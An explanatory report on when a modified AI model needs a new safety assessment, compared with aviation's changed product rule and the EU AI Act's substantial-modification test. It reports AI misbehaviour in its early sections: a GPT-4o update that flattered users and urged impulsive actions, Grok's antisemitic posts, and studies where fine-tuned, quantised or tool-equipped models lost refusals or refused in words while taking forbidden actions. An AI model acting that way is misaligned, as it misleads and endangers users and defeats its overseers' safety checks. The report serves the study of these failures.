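# When a Modified AI Model Needs a New Safety Assessment: AI Rules and Practice Compared with Derivative Aircraft

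## What a safety claim about an AI model rests on, and what a later change can undo

Companies that develop AI models usually test them for safety before release and publish some account of the results. After that, the companies and their customers keep changing the models by training them further, compressing them to run on cheaper hardware and connecting them to new software. Each new version comes with a safety claim, which is a statement, based on evidence and assumptions, that the product is safe enough for a stated use. Often part of it is an inherited claim, which someone has carried over from an earlier version without demonstrating it again. Civil aviation faced this problem long before AI did, because many new airliners are modified versions of old ones, and aviation authorities have written rules on what a modified design may keep from the old approval.

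OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in spring 2025. Each involved new training. The version of 25 April flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Staff had tested several training changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but together they seem to have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Results from automated tests of the finished version and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

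So OpenAI did test the new version, but it reused the list of things to test for from earlier launches. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the safety measures themselves as "largely the same" for GPT-5.2 as those in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 (a system card is a developer's public safety report). Even if that is accurate, the same measures can work better or worse on a different model, and finding out which requires testing the new model.

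### How developers make a model, and where the system begins

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. After collecting and cleaning data, the developer pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

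Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on a much smaller set of data, such as a collection of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring method rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests largely at this stage. Anyone who later trains the model again adjusts the same weights that produce those refusals.

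Finally, the developer builds a product around the model. The product may include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and tools such as web search. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface and other components.

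The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, similarly distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models and sets different duties for each. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks and be built into many systems, but it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The provider is the person or body that the Act holds responsible for a system or model on the market. The Act has one test for modified systems and another for modified general-purpose models, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model and sells a product built on it may have to apply both tests to determine whether it has made something new.

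### The four parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) proposed them for the most capable AI systems, and *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) provides reusable templates. The two papers divide a safety case slightly differently, but four parts matter here. The claim is what the developer wants to establish. The evidence is test results and other findings. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. The assumptions are the conditions under which the argument holds.

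Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. They also report the long-standing criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write or review.

Suppose a software firm offers clinics a chat assistant for adult patients, built on another company's model. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The firm claims that the assistant will not help patients misuse medicines. Its evidence is that the model refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests in a test. Its argument is that the assistant can only write, so a written refusal means the patient got no help. The firm assumes that the weights, system prompt and filter are the same as in the test, and that the patients are adults.

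| Later change | What someone does | What gives way first in the clinic's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Trains the model on new data, such as medical questions and answers | Evidence: the 97 refusals came from different weights |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory | Evidence, for the same reason, although the product looks unchanged |
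| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models | Evidence, and any argument that safe ingredients make a safe mixture |
| Distillation | Trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" | Evidence: the tests covered the teacher |
| New tools | Lets the assistant order prescriptions | Argument: a written refusal no longer rules out harm |
| New system prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions | Assumption that the instructions match those in the test |
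| New use | Puts the same assistant on a children's ward | Claim, which covered adult patients only |

A careful safety case allows in advance for some later changes to the model. Buhl and colleagues sketch one that covers a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and a limited amount of extra training. If the changes exceed that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case.

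### What researchers have found in changed models

The evidence that further training can undo earlier safety work is strong, though the effect varies a great deal. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models (the baseline) with versions that developers had trained further to reason step by step. Mathematics scores rose, but in the versions fine-tuned on worked reasoning, the average toxicity score of the output also rose, from 17.7% to 41.9%. It reached 40.9% even when the system prompt forbade toxic content. Reinforcement learning raised the score less, to 31.4%. The fine-tuned versions did produce fewer stereotypes than the baseline when a prompt pushed them towards bias against a named group.

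Specialising a model can also make it more or less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the general Qwen3 models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. A clinic that chose the medical version because plain Qwen3 had scored well would have been relying on a result for a different model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical family, UltraMedical, became consistently safer, while three others became less safe. Some of this variation may come from how safety is measured. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions incoherently,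 that automated judges are unreliable on such answers, and that the verdict on fine-tuning can change with the benchmark. These problems make any single score less reliable, but they don't support assuming that the original model's score still holds after fine-tuning.

Quantisation is the change people are most tempted to accept without a new assessment, since the compressed model is meant to be the same model. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 45 compressed versions of six small models and found nine cases, plus one borderline case, where writing quality held up while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten percentage points. In the worst case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, quality improved while refusals fell by 68 points. Seven of the ten cases came from two popular methods that store weights in four bits, while the mildest compression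 formats did almost no harm. The largest models tested had about seven billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to much bigger ones. Earlier work is also mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites a finding that moderate quantisation may even make a model harder to trick into unsafe answers.

Researchers disagree about what a merged model can inherit from the models combined in it. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended fine-tuned models with their own base models. Scores on a toxicity test fell towards the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed flat. The paper argues that such a mixture is always at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may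 behave unsafely in ways that none of the original models did. If so, that guarantee fails. Even if it holds, it cannot extend a safety claim about the fine-tuned model to the mixture, because it compares the mixture with the base model instead.

Kini and colleagues found that safety scores on adversarial prompts dropped from 80% to 20% in models that had learned to reason by distillation. Outsiders also may not know that a model was distilled. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository. Nearly all had a model card, a document describing the model, but a quarter of the 500 had no safety-specific fields. Developers rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had shaped theirs. Without that disclosure, someone building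 on a model cannot tell which other model's refusal behaviour it has picked up, or whether anyone has tested that behaviour.

Adding tools to a model can invalidate its safety argument even though the weights don't change. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on matching harmful requests, first in plain chat and then with tools, such as one for placing trades. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to a forbidden action in the version with tools. The 10% figure makes that model look safer than it was, because it used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests but did something forbidden every time it used one. The requests in the second set also named the tools explicitly, so the change in wording may explain some of the difference. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had already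 found cases in all six models it tested where the model refused in words but carried out the forbidden action in the same response.

Changing the system prompt can change a model's safety results considerably. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) added safety reminders to the prompt, and the failure rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. They found that prompts mostly shift how willing a model is to refuse, and have a smaller and less consistent effect on how well it separates dangerous requests from harmless ones. A new prompt can therefore raise a refusal score without making the model better at telling the two apart.

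It can also cause obvious harm. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on X. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company tracing the behaviour to a code update on the night of 7 July. If the company's account is correct, tests of the model without that instruction could easily have missed the problem.

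A system can be put to a new use without any technical change. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of the same humanoid robot working in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it touches frail people who may move unpredictably, so limits on its force matter most. In the factory the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work. Test results from the factory therefore provide little evidence about the robot's safety in the care home.

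### Inheriting evidence, rules or status

When a company says that a new version of a model inherits the safety of the old one, it may mean that the old test results also count as evidence for the new version. It may mean that the new version has to meet the standards in force when an authority approved the original, not today's standards. Or it may mean that the new version needs no new approval.

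These can occur separately. A manufacturer can repeat every test on the new version and still judge the results by a decades-old standard. A regulator can require the current standard but accept old data as proof of meeting it. A company that fine-tunes a model may keep its legal status without any evidence about the new version, if the law treats the change as too small to count. OpenAI's April 2025 launch is closest to the case of an inherited rulebook, although the rules were the company's own.

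Lee and colleagues contrast AI systems with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, but manufacturers soon change aircraft designs. An aviation authority approves a design by issuing a type certificate, and a derivative aircraft is a changed version of a design that already has one. Manufacturers build derivatives because they cost less to develop than new aircraft, and because airlines can keep many of their spare parts and much of their pilots' training. The unchanged parts also have years of service records, which are better evidence than a new design can offer at first.

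The Boeing 737 MAX made the practice controversial. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same type certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed its handling at steep nose-up angles. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. Although MCAS was new to the 737, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction as a fault they knew from earlier 737s and respond with the procedure they had already learned. Critics have since asked whether a design changed this much should have stayed on the 1967 certificate, and how much of it should have had to meet current standards, which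 is determined under aviation's changed product rule.

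## How aviation decides whether a changed aircraft is a new product

Aviation's changed product rule deals separately with a changed aircraft's approval, the standards it must meet and the evidence that it meets them. In US law, section 21.19 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations determines whether the aircraft needs a new type certificate, and section 21.101 determines which edition of the safety standards applies to it. What the manufacturer must show again depends on which parts the change affects. The EU makes the same division in points 21.A.19 and 21.A.101 of its certification rules.

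Authorities keep amending the standards to improve safety, so an aircraft's certification basis, the list of standards its design must meet, gives an edition for each one. Two airliners that leave the factory on the same day may have to meet different editions of the fuel tank rule, for example, if one is a new design and the other is derived from a 1960s design.

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote the rule in 2000, manufacturers could usually keep using older editions of the standards for a modified aircraft. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), by a committee of industry specialists, quotes the earlier rule, which applied later standards only if a change amounted to a new design or a nearly complete redesign of a component or system, and if the old standards were inadequate for it. The FAA reversed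 this default because manufacturers were launching fewer wholly new designs and repeatedly modifying old ones. A changed product must now meet the latest standards unless the manufacturer qualifies for an exception.

The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), an advisory circular, explains how to apply the rule. Manufacturers may use another method, but those that choose this one must follow all of it. The circular sorts major changes into three classes and includes tables of examples that the US, EU, Brazilian and Canadian authorities share. Minor changes automatically count as not significant.

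| Class of change | New type certificate? | Edition of the standards | What the manufacturer must show again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Yes | The latest, for the whole product | That the whole product complies, although old data may serve where they are still valid |
| Significant | No | The latest for the change and the areas it affects, unless an exception applies; the existing edition elsewhere | That the affected areas comply |
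| Not significant | No | The existing edition, if it is adequate | That the affected areas comply |

Even when a change is not significant, the manufacturer has new work to do on the affected areas. The classification only determines which edition of the rules applies to those areas. A new type certificate does not always require new tests, since the FAA may accept old data that remain valid for the changed product.

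### Following a longer fuselage through the steps

A manufacturer can make an existing airliner carry more passengers by inserting an extra section, called a plug, into the fuselage. The FAA uses this example several times in its circular.

The manufacturer first identifies the baseline, the earlier version against which it will measure the change, which must be one specific approved configuration, not a family of aircraft. It then describes the change in broad terms, such as "fuselage plug", and lists everything the change affects, including areas where it plans to reuse approved data. Earlier changes can also count toward the classification, which makes it harder to avoid a stricter class by splitting a large change into smaller ones.

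Under section 21.19, a change is substantial if it is so extensive that it requires a "substantially complete investigation of compliance". The FAA considers a change this extensive when most of the existing evidence no longer applies, because the models and methods behind the old approval cannot support an argument from similarity. Its examples for airliners include moving from a high wing to a low wing, replacing an all-metal airframe with an all-composite one, and going from subsonic to supersonic flight. A longer fuselage is usually far too small a change to qualify. The same industry committee's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (FAA, 2024) lists the Airbus A321, a stretched A320, among past derivatives that did not need a new type certificate.

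At this point the manufacturer can choose to meet the latest standards for the change and everything it affects, and then nobody needs to decide whether the change is significant. If it wants to keep some older standards, it groups its changes. Changes belong together when one cannot exist without another, or when they depend on each other. The plug makes the aircraft heavier, and the extra weight may require more thrust, so all three changes form one group. A flight deck upgrade made at the same time has its own purpose, so it is classified separately.

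Whether a change is significant can depend on the changes grouped with it. The FAA considers a redesigned cabin floor significant when it is part of a conversion from passengers to cargo, but not on its own.

The manufacturer then checks each group against three criteria. A change is automatically significant if any one of these is true:

- The aircraft no longer has the same general configuration. The change sets it apart from other models, for instance in its performance or in whether major components are interchangeable.
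- The aircraft no longer follows the same principles of construction. New materials or building methods affect the strength or operating characteristics of the whole aircraft, and the manufacturer would need to reinvestigate extensively to show compliance.
- The assumptions used for certification no longer hold. These are the evaluations and decisions behind the original approval, covering matters such as the aircraft's role, its range of speeds and altitudes, and the training of its pilots. Pressurising an unpressurised fuselage would invalidate them.

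All three criteria concern the aircraft as a whole. An unusual way of making a single component does not meet them, but adding winglets (upturned wing tips) can, because winglets may change how the whole aircraft performs.

The FAA classes a fuselage stretch as significant in its tables because it changes the general configuration and invalidates the assumptions used for certification, though it does not change the principles of construction. An accompanying increase of more than 10% in weight or thrust would be significant by itself. Reshaping the rear of the fuselage is not significant if it changes the length only slightly and needs no extensive changes elsewhere. A new cabin interior is also not significant if the fuselage length stays the same.

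The manufacturer must then identify the affected areas, which are any parts or properties of the aircraft that need a new finding of compliance because of the change, whichever edition of the standard applies. A part can be affected without being altered itself. For example, lengthening the cabin affects evacuation and the forces on passengers in an emergency landing, so the cabin is an affected area even if the manufacturer keeps the old interior.

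Some effects are harder to spot. In one version of the example, the plug is 20 feet long, and the heavier aircraft needs a four-wheel landing gear instead of a two-wheel one. The new wheels throw debris at the wing in a different pattern, which affects the fuel tank access covers, even though the manufacturer had not planned to change them.

The boundary between affected and unaffected areas can also run through a single component. If a significant change involves a new fitting for a passenger seat, the seat's structure is affected and in principle has to meet the latest standards for emergency landings. The seat fabric is not affected, so the existing finding on its flammability remains valid. The FAA suggests six questions for deciding whether an area is affected, including whether a system now functions differently around an unchanged part and whether the existing finding has become invalid.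 If the answer to any of them is yes, the area is considered affected. A manufacturer that considers an area unaffected has to justify that to the FAA.

### Grounds for keeping an older standard

The affected areas of the stretched airliner must in principle meet the standards in force on the day the manufacturer applied. Unaffected areas stay under the old edition of the standards and keep their old compliance findings.

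For an affected area, the manufacturer can use an earlier edition of the standard if it successfully argues that meeting the latest one would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical. It still has to show that the area complies with the earlier edition and cannot rely on the old finding of compliance.

When a manufacturer lengthens an aircraft with a small fuselage plug, for example, it will probably add a few rows of seats and overhead lockers identical to the existing ones. Building only those rows to a newer standard may not contribute materially to the aircraft's safety, and the FAA may accept the existing edition of the standard for consistency. The FAA also makes an exception for secondary changes, which only restore a function that the main change would otherwise have disturbed.

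A manufacturer that claims impracticality concedes that the latest standard would make the aircraft safer but argues that the gain is too small to justify the expense. The company's size and finances are irrelevant, and the cost of revising drawings or compliance documents is not a good enough reason.

In the fuel tank cover example, the latest standard requires covers that resist fire and likely impacts, and the manufacturer argues that a redesign would be impractical. The FAA counts two relevant accidents, one of which killed many people, in 200 million departures of large jets. It assumes that the manufacturer will build more than 2,000 aircraft, each making five flights a day. With 2,000 aircraft in service, that means about one accident every 27 years. Better covers would cost little, so the FAA rejects the exception. The case is also easier to decide because operating rules require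 stronger covers anyway and the FAA regards weak covers in a likely strike zone as an unsafe feature.

The stretch also requires new wiring for the fuel tank system. The FAA counts 18 fuel tank explosions in 200 million departures, including the 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800, which killed all 230 people on board. At that rate, the same fleet would have an explosion roughly every three years. The latest standard requires mandatory maintenance limits that preserve the protection against sparks and other ignition sources. The FAA estimated that this standard and related safety orders would prevent about half of such explosions (25% to 75%). It again found compliance practical because the cost was minor.

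The conversion of a passenger aircraft into a freighter had the opposite outcome. The latest standard required the structure to survive a sudden loss of pressure through a hole of 5.74 square feet. The original aircraft could survive a hole of 1.1 square feet, and the reinforced freighter could survive 3.65 at the front and 2.65 at the rear. Strengthening it further would have required major changes to the floor beams. The FAA counts four relevant accidents in 200 million departures and assumes 2,000 aircraft making two flights a day, or about one accident every 34 years. That is close to the figure for the tank covers, so the cost of compliance seems to explain the different outcome. The FAA describes the freighter as nearly in full compliance, which is generous for hole size at least, since the rear could withstand less than half the required opening.

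### When a good record can replace the latest standard

A manufacturer can use service experience, the record of an existing design in operation, to argue that meeting a newer standard would add little to safety. The FAA sees little reason to require changes to a well-understood design with an acceptable record merely because the standard is new. It makes an exception if regulators wrote the standard to fix a fault in that design, or if the record is not relevant to the standard.

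The record must be large enough and relevant to the hazard that the standard addresses. It can include accident and incident reports, repair records, flight hours and warranty claims. The manufacturer has to show that it has presented all the relevant experience, not a favourable selection, and may add data from aircraft of similar design. The FAA decides whether the evidence is enough. Millions of uneventful flights would prove little about a hazard that seldom arises in normal flying, unless the manufacturer could show how the design performs when it does arise.

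In the FAA's worked example, a manufacturer proposes to keep an earlier standard for a derivative airliner's auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies power when the main engines are off. The later standard requires a display that shows the crew whether the unit's fuel valve is open, closed or moving, because repeated failed starts can let fuel build up and cause a fire. The derivative lacks that display. The manufacturer bases its proposal on two facts: the existing fleet has used the same valve on many flights with acceptable results, and the derivative has a new control unit that stops the start and warns the crew if the valve is in the wrong position.

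This argument depends not only on the fleet's good record but also on three other facts. The valve has not changed, the manufacturer can identify the hazard behind the new standard, and an added safeguard deals with much of that hazard. If the valve had been new, the fleet's record would have been much weaker evidence.

### What the authority can still require

An exception lets a manufacturer use older standards, but none older than those in the baseline aircraft's certification basis, and some later standards apply regardless. The resulting list of standards often mixes editions, with the latest standard for one area, an intermediate one for another and the original for a third.

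The FAA finally checks that this list is adequate, even if the change is not significant. For example, if a manufacturer installs an electronic display of airspeed and altitude in an airliner whose old standards did not cover protection from lightning or strong radio fields, the FAA will require the later standards on both. If no suitable standard exists for a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for that design. The rules are easier for aeroplanes of up to 6,000 pounds, which start from their existing standards, but the FAA can require later ones if it finds a change significant in a particular area.

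Manufacturers propose a classification and a certification basis, and the FAA makes the final decision on both. The model's name does not affect whether a change counts as significant. The FAA regards names as the manufacturer's business decisions and notes that some very different aircraft share a model name, while others with minimal differences have different names.

### Proposals to change the rule

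In 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law on aircraft certification. The FAA set up the industry committee in April 2024 to consider the law's requirements on changed products, along with proposals from an international working group of aviation authorities. The voting members came from manufacturers, suppliers and trade associations, and staff from the FAA and foreign authorities were observers. The committee reported in December 2024 and, after the FAA asked for more detail, again in July 2026. Both reports contain recommendations, but only the FAA can amend sections 21.19 and 21.101.

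The FAA committee opposed using a single number, such as weight or thrust, to decide whether a change is substantial. It proposed that a change should normally require a new type certificate only if it meets three criteria. For aeroplanes, the suggested thresholds include a change of more than 40% in fuselage length, 30% in wing area, or 45% in thrust or weight. The committee pointed out that Airbus's single-aisle airliners had grown by about 30% in weight and thrust with no change to the airframe or systems beyond a longer fuselage. Past cases like this show what authorities have accepted, but they are weaker evidence of what authorities should accept. However, the authorities' own working group had also doubted that cut-off numbers alone could decide whether a change is substantial.

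#### When assumptions stop being valid

The FAA committee found the criterion on assumptions hard to apply consistently, and reported a perception that it was a "wild card" for classifying changes as significant. In 2024 the committee had proposed treating assumptions as invalid in either of two situations: a new or different aircraft-level hazard made an updated certification basis necessary, or the change was so great that the manufacturer could no longer reuse or extrapolate its original approach to showing compliance.

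In August 2025 the international authorities objected that manufacturers could then escape a significant classification by reusing or extrapolating old data. The committee thought the authorities had confused the approach (the methods of testing and analysis) with the data it produces, but rewrote the definition anyway. In the 2026 version, assumptions become invalid when a change to the aircraft's main features creates or alters a hazard to the point that the manufacturer can no longer rely on its old methods of showing compliance. A need for new test methods would be one sign of this.

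In 2024 either situation was enough to make a change significant, but the new wording seems to require both. A change that created a new hazard the manufacturer could assess with its old methods might be significant under the 2024 definition but not under the 2026 one. The stretched airliner would probably remain significant because it also has a different general configuration.

The wording matters more for changes that do not alter the aircraft's shape or structure, such as new software. In its proposed tables for helicopters, the FAA committee classes updates to avionics or flight-deck software as not significant if they neither affect how pilots interact with the aircraft nor require new verification methods. It reasons that software changes generally introduce no new hazards at aircraft level. That may be true of most updates, but MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, introduced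 such a hazard.

#### Whether a new standard can make a change significant

Section 21.101, as the committee quotes it, requires the FAA to consider a change in the context of related revisions to the standards. Yet under the FAA's circular, the importance of a later standard cannot be a reason to class a change as significant. The committee wants to resolve this contradiction by removing later standards from the decision.

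The international authorities disagree. Suppose regulators have tightened the fuel tank rules since the original approval, and the manufacturer now changes the wing. The authorities hold that the tighter rules may invalidate the old assumptions about the tanks, even if the new wing would not have been significant by itself.

The FAA committee replied that, in past practice, no later standard had made an otherwise insignificant change significant. It feared that authorities would judge the importance of standards inconsistently. It also argued that one important new standard would require the affected area to meet the latest edition of every other standard too, which could make safety improvements to older aircraft too expensive. It proposed instead that section 21.101 prohibit a manufacturer from using an earlier standard if that standard is inadequate.

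New standards could still reach old designs that way, but the burden of argument would shift from the manufacturer to the FAA. After a significant change, the latest standard applies unless the manufacturer justifies an exception, whereas after any other change, the old standard applies unless someone, in practice the FAA, shows that it is inadequate. An outdated standard is more likely to stay in use if the FAA has to make the case against it.

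The authorities also considered the 2024 definition of a "product level change" complex and imprecise. They warned that it would probably make decisions more subjective and could reduce the number of changes classed as significant. The committee replaced it with a shorter definition, which covers changes that affect the product's key characteristics, such as its physical layout, structural materials, operating limits and crew requirements. The warning was about the older wording, so it does not show that the 2026 proposals would have the same effect, but the narrower test for assumptions is a reason to check whether they would.

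#### Tracing what a change affects

The FAA committee's proposals on affected areas are stricter. Manufacturers would have to classify every component, function and characteristic of the aircraft as directly affected by the change, indirectly affected, unaffected or unclear. They would have to investigate every unclear case before the certification plan is final. Any case they did not investigate, or for which the results were inconclusive, would count as affected.

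The committee illustrates this with a new wing. The wing is directly affected, and the part of the fuselage that holds it is indirectly affected because it now carries different loads. The effect further along the fuselage is unclear. The manufacturer could attach strain gauges there and compare the loads in flight with those on the old aircraft. If the loads matched, that part would be unaffected. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to keep measuring farther from the wing until they did.

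A manufacturer could not use old data to classify an affected area as unaffected. If earlier tests had enough margin to cover the new loads, it could use them to show compliance again without repeating them, but it would still have to justify compliance under the new conditions.

Some standards would widen the search further. When replacing one cockpit display, for example, a manufacturer would have to consider the display, its mounting and its wiring, and the general standard for system safety would also require it to consider how a failure of the display could mislead the crew or spread to other systems. The committee had earlier tried to limit the search for practical reasons, but the authorities objected. The committee now agrees that a manufacturer should first find everything the change affects and only then ask for exceptions.

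In 2024 Congress sought more transparency by directing the FAA to propose a rule requiring public notice and comment before it approves an exception for impracticality. The FAA committee suggests posting each proposed exception on the FAA's website for draft documents, but would let the FAA skip the consultation if it thought comments were unlikely to add information. That would leave the FAA considerable discretion over whether to consult the public.

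#### How the committee voted

Nobody voted against the 2026 addendum. Of the 23 voting members, 16 agreed with it as written and six, including Boeing and Airbus Helicopters, agreed with comments or exceptions. The remaining member, from the aircraft maker Piper, did not vote. The members who agreed represented companies and trade associations with a stake in the rule. The foreign authorities that had raised the main objections had no vote.

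Some members of the FAA committee attached complaints to their votes on its 2024 report. The representative of Textron Aviation, which makes Cessna and Beechcraft aircraft, wrote that late revisions had left too little time for a full review. He also asked how manufacturers could trace the effects of a change if the original aircraft had no proper hazard and safety assessments. He said most products lacked them until 2012 or later. The maker of an older aircraft may therefore have to reconstruct the original safety reasoning before it can work out what a change affects.

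## When EU law treats a modified high-risk AI system as a new system

The EU AI Act has one threshold for changes to a high-risk AI system, whereas aviation sorts major changes into three classes. If a change is a substantial modification, the Act treats the result as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment. Otherwise the old assessment remains valid.

*Article 3* of the Act defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. These include requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Some systems are high-risk because EU law already requires an outside body to assess them as products, such as medical devices, or because they help keep such products safe. Others are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their intended purpose among sensitive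 uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. The requirements take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody yet knows how authorities and courts will apply the test.

### The three conditions in Article 3(23)

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, quotes the definition in full. A change is a substantial modification only if all of these are true:

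- It comes after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Because of the first condition, a developer can retrain a system as often as it likes before launch. After launch, the line between research and use is less clear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for a Brussels think tank, notes that companies often test an updated version on a random share of an existing product's users. A regulator could see this as research on a new version, which the Act largely exempts, or as use of a modified system. The Act's separate procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems requires a test plan,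 registration and the consent of the people involved.

The second condition makes the initial assessment the baseline for every later change. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broad to make that assessment. A provider that assesses recruitment software for one type of job has less work at the start, but may have to reassess it sooner. The condition doesn't specify how detailed the planning must be. Taken literally, it might let a provider escape the definition just by noting that it expects to retrain the system. CERRE reads the Act's provision on planned learning more strictly, as requiring changes to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. This reading is safer because a provider can foresee that a system will change without having evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

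Under the definition, a change can have "affected" compliance even if the system still meets every requirement and performs no worse. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory preamble, uses broader wording that covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. A provider often cannot tell whether a change has affected accuracy or bias without repeating much of the testing in a full assessment. The definition's wording could let the provider test first and then decide whether to reassess the system, while the recital's would require reassessment whenever an effect was plausible.

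A CERRE paper argues that routine updates should generally not count as substantial modifications, since a very broad reading of the term would discourage providers from improving their systems. The paper's series had support or input from CERRE members such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would have less to reassess under a narrow reading, although the paper presents its views as the author's own. The argument still has some force, because some providers will put off correcting a biased model if doing so means paying for a full reassessment.

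A change of intended purpose is enough by itself for the Act to treat a high-risk system as new, even if the software stays the same. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as set out in the provider's documents.

### Who has to reassess the system

Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if only its current user will continue to use it. Although the system is legally new, the provider may be able to reuse old test results if someone has worked out which of them still apply. CERRE cites the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, under which manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. Aviation treats unaffected areas in much the same way.

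For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The same company decides whether its change is substantial and, if so, whether the changed system complies. National authorities can challenge its decisions later. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA makes the final decision on how to classify a change before approving it.

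The duty can also pass to another company. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways a distributor, importer, deployer (an organisation that uses the system) or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system: rebranding it, substantially modifying it, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A shop chain that retrains a vendor's recruitment software could therefore become responsible for the whole assessment even if it has never seen the original training data.

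The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that this help includes adequate technical documentation, disclosure of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider now risks a fine if it does not help. It has no duty to help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception suits a general-purpose chatbot better than recruitment software, which is high-risk from the start. The Omnibus did not change the definition of substantial modification.

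CERRE found no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to inform the original provider. The provider could therefore receive complaints about its software without knowing that a customer had retrained it.

### How the test applies to recruitment software

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. The vendor has assessed the software for entry-level shop jobs only.

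Suppose the retailer's human resources (HR) department regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. If the vendor planned for this and tested how far the results might shift, the retraining is probably not a substantial modification. Otherwise, the answer depends on the retraining's effect. CERRE notes that such retraining may slightly change how well the model performs for different demographic groups, and it treats accuracy across groups as a matter of compliance. Even a small shift could count as a substantial modification if authorities follow the recital's "may affect" wording. The case for calling it one would be stronger if the department added performance reviews and attendance records, because the vendor did not train or test the original model on such data.

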